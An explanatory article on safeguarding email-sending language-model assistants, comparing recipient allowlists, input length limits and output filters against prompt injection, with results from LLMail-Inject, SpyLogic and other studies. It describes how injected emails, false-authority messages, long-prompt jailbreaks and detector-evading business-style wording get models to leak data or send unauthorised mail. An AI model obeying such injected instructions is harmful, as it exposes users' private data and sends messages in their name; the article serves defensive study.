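# Email allowlists and character limits as safeguards for language-model applications, and why output filters fail

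## An assistant that can send email, and where its checks sit

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers turn one into an assistant by surrounding it with ordinary code that feeds it documents and carries out the actions it requests. If those actions include sending email, the assistant may send the wrong thing to the wrong person. Developers often guard against this with two simple controls, both enforced in code. A recipient allowlist (called a "whitelist" in older texts) is a list of addresses or domains to which the application may send email; the code refuses all others. A character limit caps the length of the text a user may submit.

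The attack that matters most here is prompt injection, in which text gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its developer's or user's. Nylas' *Prevent prompt injection*, a guide for programmers from a company that sells email software, says the security non-profit OWASP ranks prompt injection as the top risk for applications built on language models. Email allowlists and character limits don't change the model itself. Each sits at one point on a message's path through the application and can stop only what passes that point.

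### One request, from typing to display

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can search company documents, read the employee's incoming mail and call a tool named send_email. Maria, who works in purchasing, asks it to find a supplier's latest message about a late order and pass the new delivery date on to Tom in the warehouse.

Maria's typed request first goes to the application's server, which applies the character limit before the model runs. The code counts the characters she typed and rejects the request if there are too many.

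Next the code fetches the supplier's email, and perhaps the purchase contract, for the model to use. It combines these with Maria's request and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions on how the assistant should behave) and passes everything to the model as one long text. The supplier's email may run to several pages. A limit on how much Maria can type doesn't restrict the email's length, though a developer could set a separate limit on retrieved text.

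The model then produces a tool call, a structured request with fields for the recipients, subject and body. Ordinary code has to carry out this request, and it checks the recipients against the allowlist just before sending the email. It sends the message only if every recipient is on the list, so one outside address among ten colleagues stops it, provided that the code matches addresses to the list correctly.

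A text filter can check the subject and body at the same point. It searches for forbidden words or patterns, or uses a classifier or a second model to decide whether to block the message. If the message gets through, the mail server delivers it to Tom, after which the application cannot reliably recall it.

Display is the last step, and it happens on two screens. Tom's mail program shows him the message, while Maria's chat window shows her the assistant's answer, such as a confirmation with a link to the order. To display an image, a browser requests it from whatever address the text gives, and that address can contain private data. The data then leaves the company without any call to send_email. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes regularly about prompt injection, has documented leaks through displayed links. Security people call this exfiltration, which means moving private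 data to someone who is not entitled to it. At this step, a link filter removes links and images that point to unapproved domains. A content security policy does a similar job inside the browser by telling it which domains a page may load images and other resources from.

The allowlist, the text filter and the link filter are all output-side filters because they act after the model has run, but the allowlist and the text filter check very different things. IBM's *How to prevent prompt injection attacks* points out that developers can hardly parameterise a model's input, meaning put it into fixed fields with a known format, but they can parameterise whatever the model sends to other software. An email's recipient is a value in such a field, so code can compare it with a list and reach the same answer every time, whatever the model was tricked into writing elsewhere. This kind of test is an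 argument check. The body of the email is also a field, but it holds free text, and the same secret can be worded in endless ways, so a text filter has to estimate what the words mean.

WithSecure (2024), a Finnish security company, drew up a one-page map of defences for a webinar. The map places text inspection both before and after the model and lists content security policy among the measures for output. For tools, WithSecure recommends least privilege, which means giving the assistant no more access than its job requires, and "downstream checks" in the software that receives the request. A recipient allowlist is one such check.

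### Why the model confuses data with instructions

The assistant should treat everything in the supplier's email as data, whether it is a delivery date of 14 March or an instruction to the assistant, because the supplier has no authority over Maria's assistant. The model, however, receives the system prompt, Maria's request and the email as a single sequence of word fragments. Developers can put markers around the email, but the markers are part of the same sequence. The model learns in training to give them weight, and no separate mechanism makes it obey them.

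Databases, which take commands in a language called SQL, had a similar problem: attackers would slip commands into places where the program expected a name or a number. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the values separately, so that the database never treats a value as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting an equivalent fix for language models. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* reviews the usual measures, including detecting injection attempts, training models to put instructions above anything in the data that resembles one, and marking for the model which part is data. In NCSC's view, all of them impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". WithSecure attributes the problem to the lack of a parser or syntax tree that could keep instructions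 and data apart in natural language.

As an example of such an overlay, Nylas advises programmers to enclose the body of each email in an explicit boundary and tell the model, in the system prompt, that everything inside is content to analyse and never an order to follow. This is sensible and takes almost no effort. But it is one more instruction to the model, so it relies on the same instruction-following that the attacker is trying to subvert.

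The NCSC prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges gets to make a request for them. Maria's assistant can read her documents and send mail in her name. The supplier can do neither, but a successful injection would let the supplier do both through the assistant. Programmers can fix a classical confused deputy, but with a language model they have to assume that some confusion will remain and limit its consequences.

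There is good evidence on the other side. Willison (2026) reports on a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his assistant, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and make it leak a secret. About 2,000 people took part and none of their 6,000 attempts worked. Willison thinks that the AI companies' training has made these attacks much harder to pull off, but he still advises against any production system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because failed attempts do not rule out a better one. That seems the right reading. Resistance to many attacks is a fact about frequency, while a developer who relies on the model as the only barrier needs a guarantee. (Attackers are also persistent: for *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest against email assistants, 839 participants produced 208,095 different submissions.)

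Injected instructions can reach the model by two routes. In direct injection, the application's user types them in. In indirect injection, they arrive in content that the model reads, such as an email or a file, and their author needs no account with the company. The user may never notice indirect injection, because the instructions can be hidden. Microsoft (2025) describes instructions in white text on a white background or in non-printing characters, and notes that they can come from any source an attacker can influence, including an email to the victim or a shared document. Heinzelmann and Port (2025), in *Stealing Emails via Prompt Injections*, found such a flaw in a real email client that adds a chat assistant to a Google Mail account. They could hide instructions inside a formatted (HTML) email, and the model interpreted them without direct interaction by the user.

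A character limit on Maria's typing affects only direct injection, because the supplier's email enters the application further along. An allowlist applies to both routes, because the forged request has to pass through the same tool call either way. Willison calls the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta". Maria's assistant has all three. Removing any one would prevent data theft by an injected email, but the assistant could then no longer do the job she asked of it. An allowlist is a compromise that lets the assistant send email, but only to approved recipients.

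### SpyLogic, a game about the same kind of assistant

Scott Logic, a British software consultancy, began work in 2023 on a game that teaches these attacks and opened it to the public on 14 December that year. *Welcome to SpyLogic* (Scott Logic, 2023) presents the game as an open-source "playground" with a story mode and a sandbox mode. The player is a spy with access to a chatbot that employees of Scott Brew, a fictional drinks manufacturer, use to look up company information and send emails. On each of three levels, the player must get a secret, such as the name of a project, out of the chatbot and have it emailed to the spy's handler.

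According to the developers' wiki for Spy Logic, a player wins a level by sending an email containing the right word, phrase or value to the correct address. The code checks for this after an email is sent, and seeing the secret in the chat window does not count. The outcome therefore depends on two fields of one tool call, the recipient and the body. If a developer added an allowlist to the sending code and left the handler's address off it, every level would become unwinnable, however thoroughly the player had fooled the model. A keyword filter on the body would work nearly as well inside the game, because only an email with the right word in it can win. It would be less effective against a real spy, who could use a paraphrase or translation of the secret.

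Scott Logic's *How our whole team became undercover spies to learn about Prompt Injection* lists these defences: character limits on user input, blocks on specific words and phrases, a separate language model that looks for injection in the user's message, and changes to the "system role", the game's name for the system prompt. In sandbox mode, the player can turn defences on and off, configure them and try to get past them. According to Spy Logic's wiki, the code applies defences to chat messages only in the sandbox and on level 3 of story mode. On the earlier levels, protecting the secret therefore depends mostly on the wording of the system role, which Scott Logic strengthens from level to level.

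The character limit is therefore a configurable cap on the length of the player's own messages. Spy Logic stores the defence configuration, chat history and sent emails separately for each level. Drupal's *Input Length Limit Guardrail* documents a similar control for the Drupal web-publishing system, with a default limit of 5,000. One setting determines whether that limit counts characters or tokens, the word fragments that models process. A token of English averages about four characters, so the same number can permit roughly four times as much text when it counts tokens. Another setting determines whether the limit covers the last user message or the entire conversation.

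SpyLogic leaves out some of the threats Maria's assistant faces. The player types every attack, so the game covers only direct injection, and no outside supplier can write to the chatbot. The game is also ageing. It offered a choice between OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the listing for Scott Logic's repository, *ScottLogic/prompt-injection*, shows that the code last changed in October 2024. How easily players beat those models is a poor guide to current ones, but the arrangement of model, tool and checks has dated much less.

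### What an attacker may want

Scott Logic's staff attacked their own system before they released it, and between them the tests and the game cover three different goals.

An attacker may have one of three goals. The first is to get the assistant to reveal a secret to the user, which matters when the assistant can access information the user isn't entitled to see. A colleague found that the model kept its secret when he tried various known tricks, but revealed it within a few sentences after he switched to Hindi. The second goal is to send data to an outsider, which is the players' task in the game. The third is to send a harmful message to an insider. Scott Logic's testers had the chatbot play a drug-maker from a television series, and it wrote instructions for making methamphetamine and emailed them to a pretend colleague. In an office, a more likely and more dangerous example is an email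 to Tom from Maria's real address, asking him to release goods or approve a payment.

In the table, "Yes" means that a control is aimed at that goal, regardless of how well it works.

| Control | Where it acts | Reveal a secret to the user | Send data to an outsider | Send a harmful message to an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character limit | Typed text, before the model | Indirectly | Indirectly | Indirectly |
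| Recipient allowlist | Tool call, before sending | No | Yes | No |
| Text filter | Chat answer and email body | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Link filter | Display of the answer or email | No | Yes | Only for harmful links |

The character limit is marked "indirectly" because it targets a method of attack, regardless of the attacker's goal. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends length limits against "Do Anything Now" and virtualisation attacks. In these attacks, the attacker sets up a persona or an imaginary world for the model to act in, and the setup is often long.

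The allowlist doesn't block the harmful message to Tom, because Tom is a colleague and belongs on the list. Nylas recommends human approval for risky actions alongside an allowlist. If Maria had to approve the email, she might well notice a payment request she never made. Without her approval, only the text filter could stop an injected instruction from producing a plausible email to a permitted address, and that filter has to classify free text.

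## Limits on input length

The character limit on what Maria types is about the easiest control in the application to implement, and about the most predictable. How much it protects her depends on how much of the danger comes from typed input and whether attackers need more characters than honest users do.

### Counting, rejecting and cutting

A web page can display a counter and stop accepting text at 500 characters, but an attacker can send a request straight to the server without opening the page. The server therefore has to count the characters itself, and the counter in the browser only helps honest users stay within the limit.

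The developer also chooses what happens to a message that is too long. Salesforce advises leaving user-controlled data out of the prompt if it fails a check. The sample code in the *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* tidies the text, for example by collapsing repeated spaces, then silently keeps only the first 10,000 characters. A silent cut can change the meaning of an honest request. Suppose Maria pastes in a long email thread, asks the assistant to send Tom a summary, and adds at the end that she wants to see the draft first. If the cut removes her last sentence, the model receives a request that still makes sense but lacks her condition. It is safer to reject the message and tell her the limit.

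The word "character" can mean several things. The emoji of a man, a woman, a girl and a boy looks like one character on screen. Unicode, the standard that assigns numbers to characters, represents it with seven numbers, called code points, one for each person and one for each of the three invisible joiners between them. JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, measures text in UTF-16 units. It gives the emoji a length of 11, because each person takes two units and each joiner takes one. In UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the internet, the emoji takes up 25 bytes.

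Plain English hides these differences. Here is a paragraph Maria might type:

> Please find the supplier's latest message about the late order. Send the new delivery date to Tom in the warehouse, and copy me in.

| Unit | Family emoji | Maria's paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Visible characters | 1 | 131 |
| Code points | 7 | 131 |
| UTF-16 units | 11 | 131 |
| UTF-8 bytes | 25 | 131 |
| Model tokens | Varies by model | About 30 |

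If her phone inserts a curly apostrophe in "supplier's", the paragraph grows to 133 bytes. The token count may also change, but the other counts stay the same.

Developers who test only in English can easily miss errors in how length limits work. Python counts code points, while browsers usually count UTF-16 code units, so a browser counter and a Python server can disagree about whether the same message fits. A limit of 500 bytes in UTF-8 allows 500 English letters but only 166 Hindi characters, which take three bytes each. Cutting a family-of-four emoji after its fifth code point turns it into a family of three.

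Counting visible characters to enforce the limit is a more serious mistake. Unicode sets no maximum on how many code points can combine into one visible character, and some code points are invisible, so a message could pass a 500-character check and still carry thousands of code points to the model. The *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* lists invisible characters among the ways to hide an instruction. A sound design removes invisible characters the application doesn't need and enforces the limit in code points or bytes. It also counts tokens if the aim is to control cost.

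### Why developers set a limit

OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a page of advice for developers, recommends limiting how much text a user can enter because this "helps avoid prompt injection", but it doesn't suggest a number or cite a test. It also recommends limiting the length of the model's output to reduce misuse. The cheat sheet's sample code rejects any answer over 5,000 characters, which would stop the assistant from reciting a whole contract but not from revealing a password.

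OWASP's reason has more to do with money and computing power. Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* lists a check on input size among its measures against attackers who overload an application or run up its bill ("denial of wallet"). Cloud services typically charge for models by use, so a cap limits how much one typed message can add to the bill. A whole conversation can add much more, because a chat application usually resends the earlier messages with each new one. With a 500-character cap, the user's text can reach 500 characters in the first call, 1,000 in the second and 5,000 in the tenth, for a total of 27,500 over ten turns. OWASP also recommends limits on how many requests each user can make, and those matter at least as much here.

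A character limit can also help a classifier that checks input for injected instructions before the model runs. Some of these classifiers read only a fixed number of tokens. If the classifier reads 500 tokens and the application accepts 5,000 characters, or about 1,250 tokens, then about 750 tokens reach the model unchecked. For English text, a limit of 2,000 characters would let the classifier read roughly the whole input.

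The alternative is to split long text into segments and run the detector on each, but this causes more false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless documents with 20 segments. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on long documents split into segments of different sizes. Smaller segments produced many more false alarms, larger ones let more attacks through, and no detector balanced the two well at any size. A character limit avoids this problem for typed text, but the documents that the assistant retrieves are still long.

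### Attacks that need a long prompt

The best security argument for a cap is that some attacks need a long prompt. Besides the personas and imaginary worlds that Salesforce warns about, the best-known example is many-shot jailbreaking, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2024. A jailbreak gets a model to give an answer it was trained to refuse. In the many-shot version, the attacker fills the prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then adds the real question at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer it. The attack became practical only when models could accept very long prompts.

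Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested whether these attacks succeed because of their examples or their length. To vary the number of examples without changing the length, they made sets of 128, 512 and 2,048 harmful exchanges, with each set filling 128,000 tokens. They tested open models from the Llama and Qwen families on 50 requests that models had refused without the extra text. Success depended mainly on length. Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones, and better on the Llama models. Even meaningless filler text had an effect.

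At about four characters per token, 128,000 tokens is around half a million characters, so almost any character limit blocks the full-length attack. But Kim and colleagues also found that when the prompt opened with a hostile instruction, attacks succeeded more often at 512 to 1,024 tokens, less often as the prompt grew, and more often again near the maximum length. In English, the early rise falls at roughly 2,000 to 4,000 characters, within the 5,000-character default of Drupal's guardrail. With a harmless opening instruction, the models mostly showed only the late rise.

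Later work has left the mechanism unsettled. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) found that random text had much less effect than text related to the harmful request. It used a different attack, so both results may be right.

Other defenses leave the prompt at its full length. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of a refused request. With that example included, the prompts in its tests averaged between 1,647 and 5,330 tokens, or very roughly 6,600 to 21,000 characters. A 5,000-character cap would reject typical prompts from these tests, while the cheat sheet's truncation at 10,000 characters would leave the shorter ones intact.

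However, many-shot jailbreaking has limited relevance to Maria's assistant, because it is a way to overcome refusals and a model has no general reason to refuse to send an email. An attacker who wants the purchase contract forwarded has to make the model misidentify who is making the request, and that can take very little text.

### Short instructions, several turns and retrieved text

Liu and colleagues tested injections of very different lengths. Their collection covers four tasks, including reviewing an academic paper and summarising an email thread. For the paper review, the shortest injection is a one-sentence, 45-character instruction to give a high score, and the longest is about 760 characters and written as if it came from the conference's organisers. In the email task, the attacker wants the summary to include a link they have chosen. The table gives attack success rates for three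 of the eight models in the main test.

| Model | Paper: plain order | Paper: false authority | Email: plain order | Email: false authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 21% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 82% | 1% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 79% | 0% | 68% |

One sentence was often enough to corrupt a paper review. In the email task, the plain order almost never worked on the two GPT models, while the false message from an authority usually did. The false-authority message is longer, but it also makes a different appeal, so the gap can't be attributed to length alone. These models are older, but a newer one, GPT-5.6, did not resist much better. The false-authority injection succeeded on it in 61% of cases on average across the four jobs, compared with 8% in which it gave the attacker's desired answer without any injection.

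An early prompt-injection game provides similar evidence. In *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024), players wrote prompts to guard a virtual bank account, and other players tried to talk the model into granting access. The researchers sorted 3,912 distinct successful attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by their main strategy. The largest group, with 374 attacks, asked or ordered the model to do what the player wanted. Another 304 began with the same characters repeated many times, which a tight cap would hinder. The researchers call these counts very rough, and the model is long out of date. Still, a limit that blocks padding would not stop a short direct request. The injection in the Copilot Cowork case, discussed later with permitted recipients, was five lines long.

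An attacker who needs more room can use several messages. The *LLM Prompt Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* describes attacks that establish a code early in a conversation and use it later, or plant an instruction that takes effect in a later exchange, although it gives no success rates. A limit on each message doesn't stop these attacks. A limit on the whole conversation, which Drupal's guardrail can apply, restricts the total length but also cuts off honest users who have a lot to discuss.

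The larger gap is text that users don't type into the application. Suppose the server limits each message to 500 characters and Maria sends ten messages, so the limit covers at most 5,000 characters. If the assistant also retrieves ten emails of 5,000 characters each, the model receives another 50,000. Excluding the system prompt and the model's own replies, the limit covers at most 5,000 of 55,000 characters, or about 9%. Lowering the limit to 250 characters would make Maria's work harder and reduce that share to under 5%, because the emails would stay the same length.

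That percentage measures how much text the cap covers, and the share of attacks the cap stops could be higher or lower. The cap stops no attacks by a dishonest supplier, who writes only the email.

### Does limiting retrieved text help?

A developer could also cut each retrieved email to a fixed length, but this is a poor way to remove injections because the sender can put the instruction first. In the email task, Liu and colleagues found that the injection worked 62% of the time at the front of the thread and 70% at the end. The difference was larger in code review, with 53% at the front and 87% at the end. Position can therefore matter, but an attacker who knew about the cut would still have a good chance of succeeding.

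*MINE* (Phan, Pham and Nguyen, 2026) tested whether shorter contexts also help models resist injections. It used 694 pairs of passages, each pair with the same question and answer, in which one passage was short and the other averaged 4,032 words. Without a defence, five standard attacks succeeded about equally often in both. The average success rate went from 87.2% in short passages to 87.4% in long ones on the smallest model, from 70% to 76% on the largest, and from 76% to 73% on the third.

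Some defences were much less effective in long passages. When the prompt began with a reminder not to follow instructions in the data, the attack success rate rose from 43% in short passages to 81% in long ones. Phan and colleagues think the extra text dilutes the warning. But when the prompt repeated the user's question after the passage, attacks on all three models succeeded slightly less often in long passages than in short ones.

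Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern using academic papers. They kept the paper, attack and model the same but varied how much of the paper they gave the model, using the abstract, the abstract with two more sections, or the full text.

| Defence | Abstract | Abstract and two sections | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 93% | 98% |
| PromptLocate, which finds and deletes the injected text | 13% | 19% | 45% |
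| MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to resist injection | 0% | 2% | 78% |

With 100 papers in the set, chance could explain the small rise in the first row but not the rise from 0% to 78%. Liu and colleagues do not know whether the added text dilutes the defence or the position of the injection matters more. Some values also differ between their text and their tables (the figures above come from the tables), so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its exact size.

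Two narrower tests found that attack success did not rise steadily with length. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) compared 15 files in software projects and found that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded slightly less often in longer files. The correlation (−0.34, p = 0.22) could easily be chance, and 15 files are too few to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. *Divide and Inject* (2026) varied the filler text in one attack from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Overall success peaked at 8,000 tokens, and the effect of length differed with the setting and the attacker's goal. The next section covers a finding on longer contexts from the LLMail-Inject contest.

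These tests suggest that limiting the length of retrieved text does little to protect an undefended model but can keep inputs short enough for some defences to work. A developer who relies on such a defence should test it on documents as long as the ones the assistant will read, because a result on 200-word passages is weak evidence of how the defence will perform on a 4,000-word email thread.

Phan and colleagues propose a more selective limit. Their method, MINE, splits the retrieved text into spans of at least 50 characters and keeps a fixed number of them, 40 for the long passages. It represents the question and each span as a list of numbers, called an embedding, that captures meaning. For a set of spans whose average embedding has cosine similarity *s* to the question, the method computes

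relevance = −½ log(1 − *s*²)

and subtracts 0.4 times the variance of the spans around that average. It looks for the weighting of spans that maximises the result, then keeps the spans with the highest weights. An instruction to write a shoe advertisement scores badly if the question is about architecture, so it tends to drop out.

On the long passages, this reduced average attack success to between 0.4% and 1.6%. An adaptive attacker, who knew the method and wrote injections on the same topic as the document, succeeded 23% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell to 65%. The adaptive case is more realistic for Maria, because a dishonest supplier would naturally write about the late order, so the injected text would be relevant to her question.

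### Honest users and short fields

A tight cap most affects people with complicated requests. If Maria wants help with a dispute, she may need to paste in three emails and explain what the company has already agreed to. With a 500-character limit, she must leave out context, split the request into several messages or upload it as a file. Leaving out context makes a wrong answer more likely. The other two options get around the cap, because a limit on each message doesn't limit the total across several messages and may not cover uploaded files. For an open chat box, a generous limit that controls cost and stops extremely long prompts is easier to justify than a tight one meant to stop prompt injection.

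Short fields with a known format are different. If the application needs only a purchase-order number, it can accept exactly ten digits and reject everything else. An attacker then has no room for an instruction, and Maria loses nothing because every valid order number still fits. The restriction to digits is essential, since a 60-character box for a supplier's name would have room for the 45-character instruction that Liu and colleagues used. OpenAI recommends validated dropdown fields for such cases. Maria would pick the supplier from the company's own list, and the server would reject any name that isn't on it.

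## How often an injected email makes the model send one

If the supplier hides an instruction in an email to Maria, the recipient check is needed only if the model follows that instruction and calls send_email. In published tests, which used different models, goals and attackers, the success rate ranged from zero in about 6,000 emails to almost three in four.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

The most detailed public record comes from *LLMail-Inject*, in which Microsoft and two research institutes let people attack a simulated mail client with an assistant much like Maria's. A participant wrote the subject and body of one email, which the system added to a database of invented emails. A simulated user then sent the model a fixed request, and the model read the retrieved emails and could call send_email.

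| Level | The user's request | Emails the model read | Place of the attacker's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summarise the latest emails | 2 | Last |
| 2 | Summarise the latest emails | 10 | Middle |
| 3 | A question about a named project | The 10 most relevant | Depends on relevance |
| 4 | A question about a quarterly budget | The 10 most relevant | Depends on relevance |

On the first three levels, the attacker won if the assistant sent the word "confirmation" to a particular outside address. On level 4, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox, so only that level tested data theft.

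The organisers tried five defences. Spotlighting puts boundaries around the emails, replaces their spaces with a random string and tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked that way. Prompt Shield is a Microsoft classifier that detects injections. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails to estimate whether its task has shifted. The LLM judge is a second model told to flag injections. The fifth combined the other four. None of them was a recipient allowlist, so the contest gives some idea of how many forged calls an allowlist would have to stop.

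The first phase of the LLMail-Inject challenge ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and had 40 combinations of four levels, five defences and two models. The models were Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, both now old. Participants knew how each defence worked, and after every attempt they learned whether it had escaped detection, triggered the email tool and produced the right address and content. They could not read the assistant's answer. In Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the grand prize winner, who beat 36 of the 40 combinations, objected to this restriction because a real attacker would first test on their own account.

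A second phase with stronger defences followed in March and April 2025. Over both phases, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts with 208,095 different emails. About 29,000 of those emails (14%) got a model to call send_email, and about 3,000 (1.4%) also got past the defence in place.

The organisers also counted how many first-phase attempts got through each stage. About 180,000 of the 371,000 attempts went undetected, and the model called send_email in 7,200 of these. Of those calls, 6,100 used the attacker's address and 3,000 also had the right content, which is under 1% of all attempts. The model called the tool another 34,000 times among the 183,000 attempts that a detector flagged. A recipient check would therefore have handled about 7,000 calls if placed after the detectors, and about 41,000 without them.

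### How each defence did

The figure of under 1% makes the defences look stronger than they were, because most attempts were steps towards an email that worked. The share of teams that eventually succeeded is a better measure of what a determined attacker can do. The table gives that share for level 4 with GPT-4o-mini, where the attacker had to steal the forecast. It also shows how many times successful teams failed before their first success, averaged over levels. After the contest, the organisers ran the detectors on every first-phase email that had triggered the tool, and separately measured false alarms on 1,000 real business emails from the energy company Enron.

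| Defence | Teams that got through | Failures before first win | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | 60% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – | – |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3 version) | 44% | 159 | 76% | 4% |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 5% |
| All combined | 17% | – | 99.8% | 10% |

The LLM judge caught 99.4% of these attacks, yet about a third of the teams that tried to beat it on level 4 succeeded. The two figures are compatible because a team could fail hundreds of times at no cost and needed to win once. (The averages also hide enormous variation between teams.)

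Prompt Shield was the worst at catching attacks, perhaps because some of them look like ordinary office mail. One successful email in the organisers' report reads like a colleague chasing a confirmation that should already have gone out. A classifier that goes by the text alone has little basis for telling such an email from a real request. An updated version of Prompt Shield caught 68% of the first-phase attacks but only 49% of those from the second phase, when participants faced tougher defences.

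The organisers also found that longer contexts led to more successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Level 1, with only two emails, had the lowest share of winning teams. But the injected email was the last one on level 1 and in the middle on level 2, so length and position changed together. For Phi-3, success was lowest on level 4 instead.

In the second phase, nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the organisers had changed the classifier, the judge's instructions, the system prompt and several other things at once, so they cannot tell which change caused it.

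### Why the failure rates of stacked detectors don't multiply

Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their misses are independent, meaning that an email that fools the first is no more likely than any other to fool the second. We can check this with the replays of the first-phase attacks. The middle column below multiplies the separate miss rates, and the last column shows the share of attacks that every detector missed.

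| Detectors | Missed, if independent | Missed in fact |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield and TaskTracker (Phi-3) | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| TaskTracker (Phi-3) and TaskTracker (Phi-4) | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Prompt Shield and both TaskTrackers | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| All of these and the LLM judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

Multiplying the miss rates of all four detectors predicts that about two of the 25,323 attacks would escape. About 50 did, which makes the prediction too low by a factor of about 30. The LLM judge alone missed around 150 attacks. Adding the other three detectors removed about two thirds of those misses, but would have removed about 99% if the detectors' misses were independent.

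The likely reason is that the same emails are hard for all the defenses. An injection that looks like ordinary business has few odd phrases for the classifier to find and gives the judge an innocent explanation. The two TaskTrackers use the same method on related models, and they overlap heavily. An adaptive attacker makes the problem worse by searching for an email that passes every layer.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate defences can also overestimate how often an attack gets past all of them. Emails that a detector flagged triggered the tool about 19% of the time, compared with 4% for undetected emails. Blunt instructions work better on the model but are easier to spot, so the detectors tended to catch the emails that were most likely to work. Part of the gap arose because some participants sent harmless emails to see how the detectors would react. To measure the failure rate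 of the combined defences, a developer has to attack them together and count how many attacks succeed.

The combined detectors also flagged 10% of the harmless Enron emails, a rate the organisers consider too high for real use without further adjustment.

Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* assumes that no detector catches every injection. Google therefore adds fixed rules outside the model that restrict which web addresses its Gemini assistant can open or send data to. A recipient check is another such rule, and wording that fools four detectors does not affect it.

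### The same emails on newer models

The organisers later replayed the contest's attacks on models the contest had not used, and counted any unauthorised call to the email tool as a success. The success rate was 58% for GPT-4o, 47% for GPT-5 mini and 23% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. It was 32% for Meta SecAlign 70B, a larger relative of the injection-resistant model that collapsed on full-length academic papers. These rates can't be compared with the contest's "under 1%", because the contest also required the email to evade the detectors and make the model call the tool with the right arguments.

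The same models scored much lower on earlier benchmarks, which build their attacks from a few fixed templates. In those benchmarks' tests of assistants with tools, SecAlign stayed below 5% and GPT-5 at or below 0.2%. Both were far less safe against emails that people had written and revised than those scores suggested.

To test models newer than GPT-5, the organisers had GPT-5.4 write another 500 emails from a list of techniques that had worked in the contest. Of these, 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 against GPT-5.2 (2%). These rates are for first drafts, so an attacker who revised the failed emails should do better.

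### An attack designed for email assistants

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) developed an attack specifically for email assistants. They tested it on six models with four frameworks, the ready-made software that connects a model to tools. The attack had four goals: stealing a private email, sending a phishing link to a contact, showing the user a false answer, and cluttering or deleting mail. For each goal and model, they ran five attack emails on each of the four frameworks, for a total of 480 trials.

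The attack succeeded in 353 of 480 cases (73.54%). Under the same conditions, four standard template attacks had success rates between 4.58% and 8.13%. The best automated method for refining an attack in advance reached 33.13%.

The new attack worked in 173 of 240 trials (72%) on the first two goals, the only ones that require the assistant to send an email, so the headline rate is a reasonable estimate of how often an injected email makes the model send one. Across all four goals, the attack's success rate ranged from 57.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% on DeepSeek-V3.2. Template attacks made the assistant send an email once in 160 trials on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 18 times on DeepSeek-V3.2, so a developer who tested Claude with templates alone would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

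Warnings in the prompt and boundaries around the emails barely helped, leaving the attack's success rate above 71%. Policies that restrict what the assistant may do with its tools worked much better, and one reduced the rate to 26.67%. Wu and colleagues also built a defence that stopped all 480 attacks, but they designed it around this attack, and its performance against others is unknown. Four popular spam filters flagged between 5% and 9% of the attack emails, so they would not have helped much.

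The 73.54% figure comes from a separate experiment from the one on the 63 applications. Wu and colleagues searched GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models, and kept the 63 email assistants they could get working. They ran each one with all six models on Gmail, then with GPT-5.2 on up to ten email services. In each test, they tried to steal a private email, using invented contents and their own accounts. Every combination of application, model and email service eventually leaked the email, after fewer than two attempts on average. The total of 870 combinations seems to count GPT-5.2 on Gmail twice, which would leave 807 different ones, but this doesn't affect the result.

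This is strong evidence about assistants that small developers build from public parts. It is weaker evidence about the assistants built into large commercial mail services, whose makers can add defences that outsiders don't see. The researchers reported the flaws to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged them, but the flaws were still not fixed when the paper came out.

### Six thousand emails that failed

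By contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 never revealed its secret in hackmyclaw, the email challenge that Willison reported on. The assistant, called Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants, and had access to a file of secrets. About 15 lines of security instructions put the file off limits and barred Fiu from revealing credentials or carrying out commands because of something in an email.

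According to hackmyclaw (2026), the challenge's website, Fiu also had instructions not to reply without human approval. Nothing in the code enforced this. Fernando Irarrázaval, who ran the challenge, confirmed on Hacker News, where he posts as cuchoi, that Fiu could technically send email. So for most of these attempts the only barrier was the model and its prompt, which makes the result impressive.

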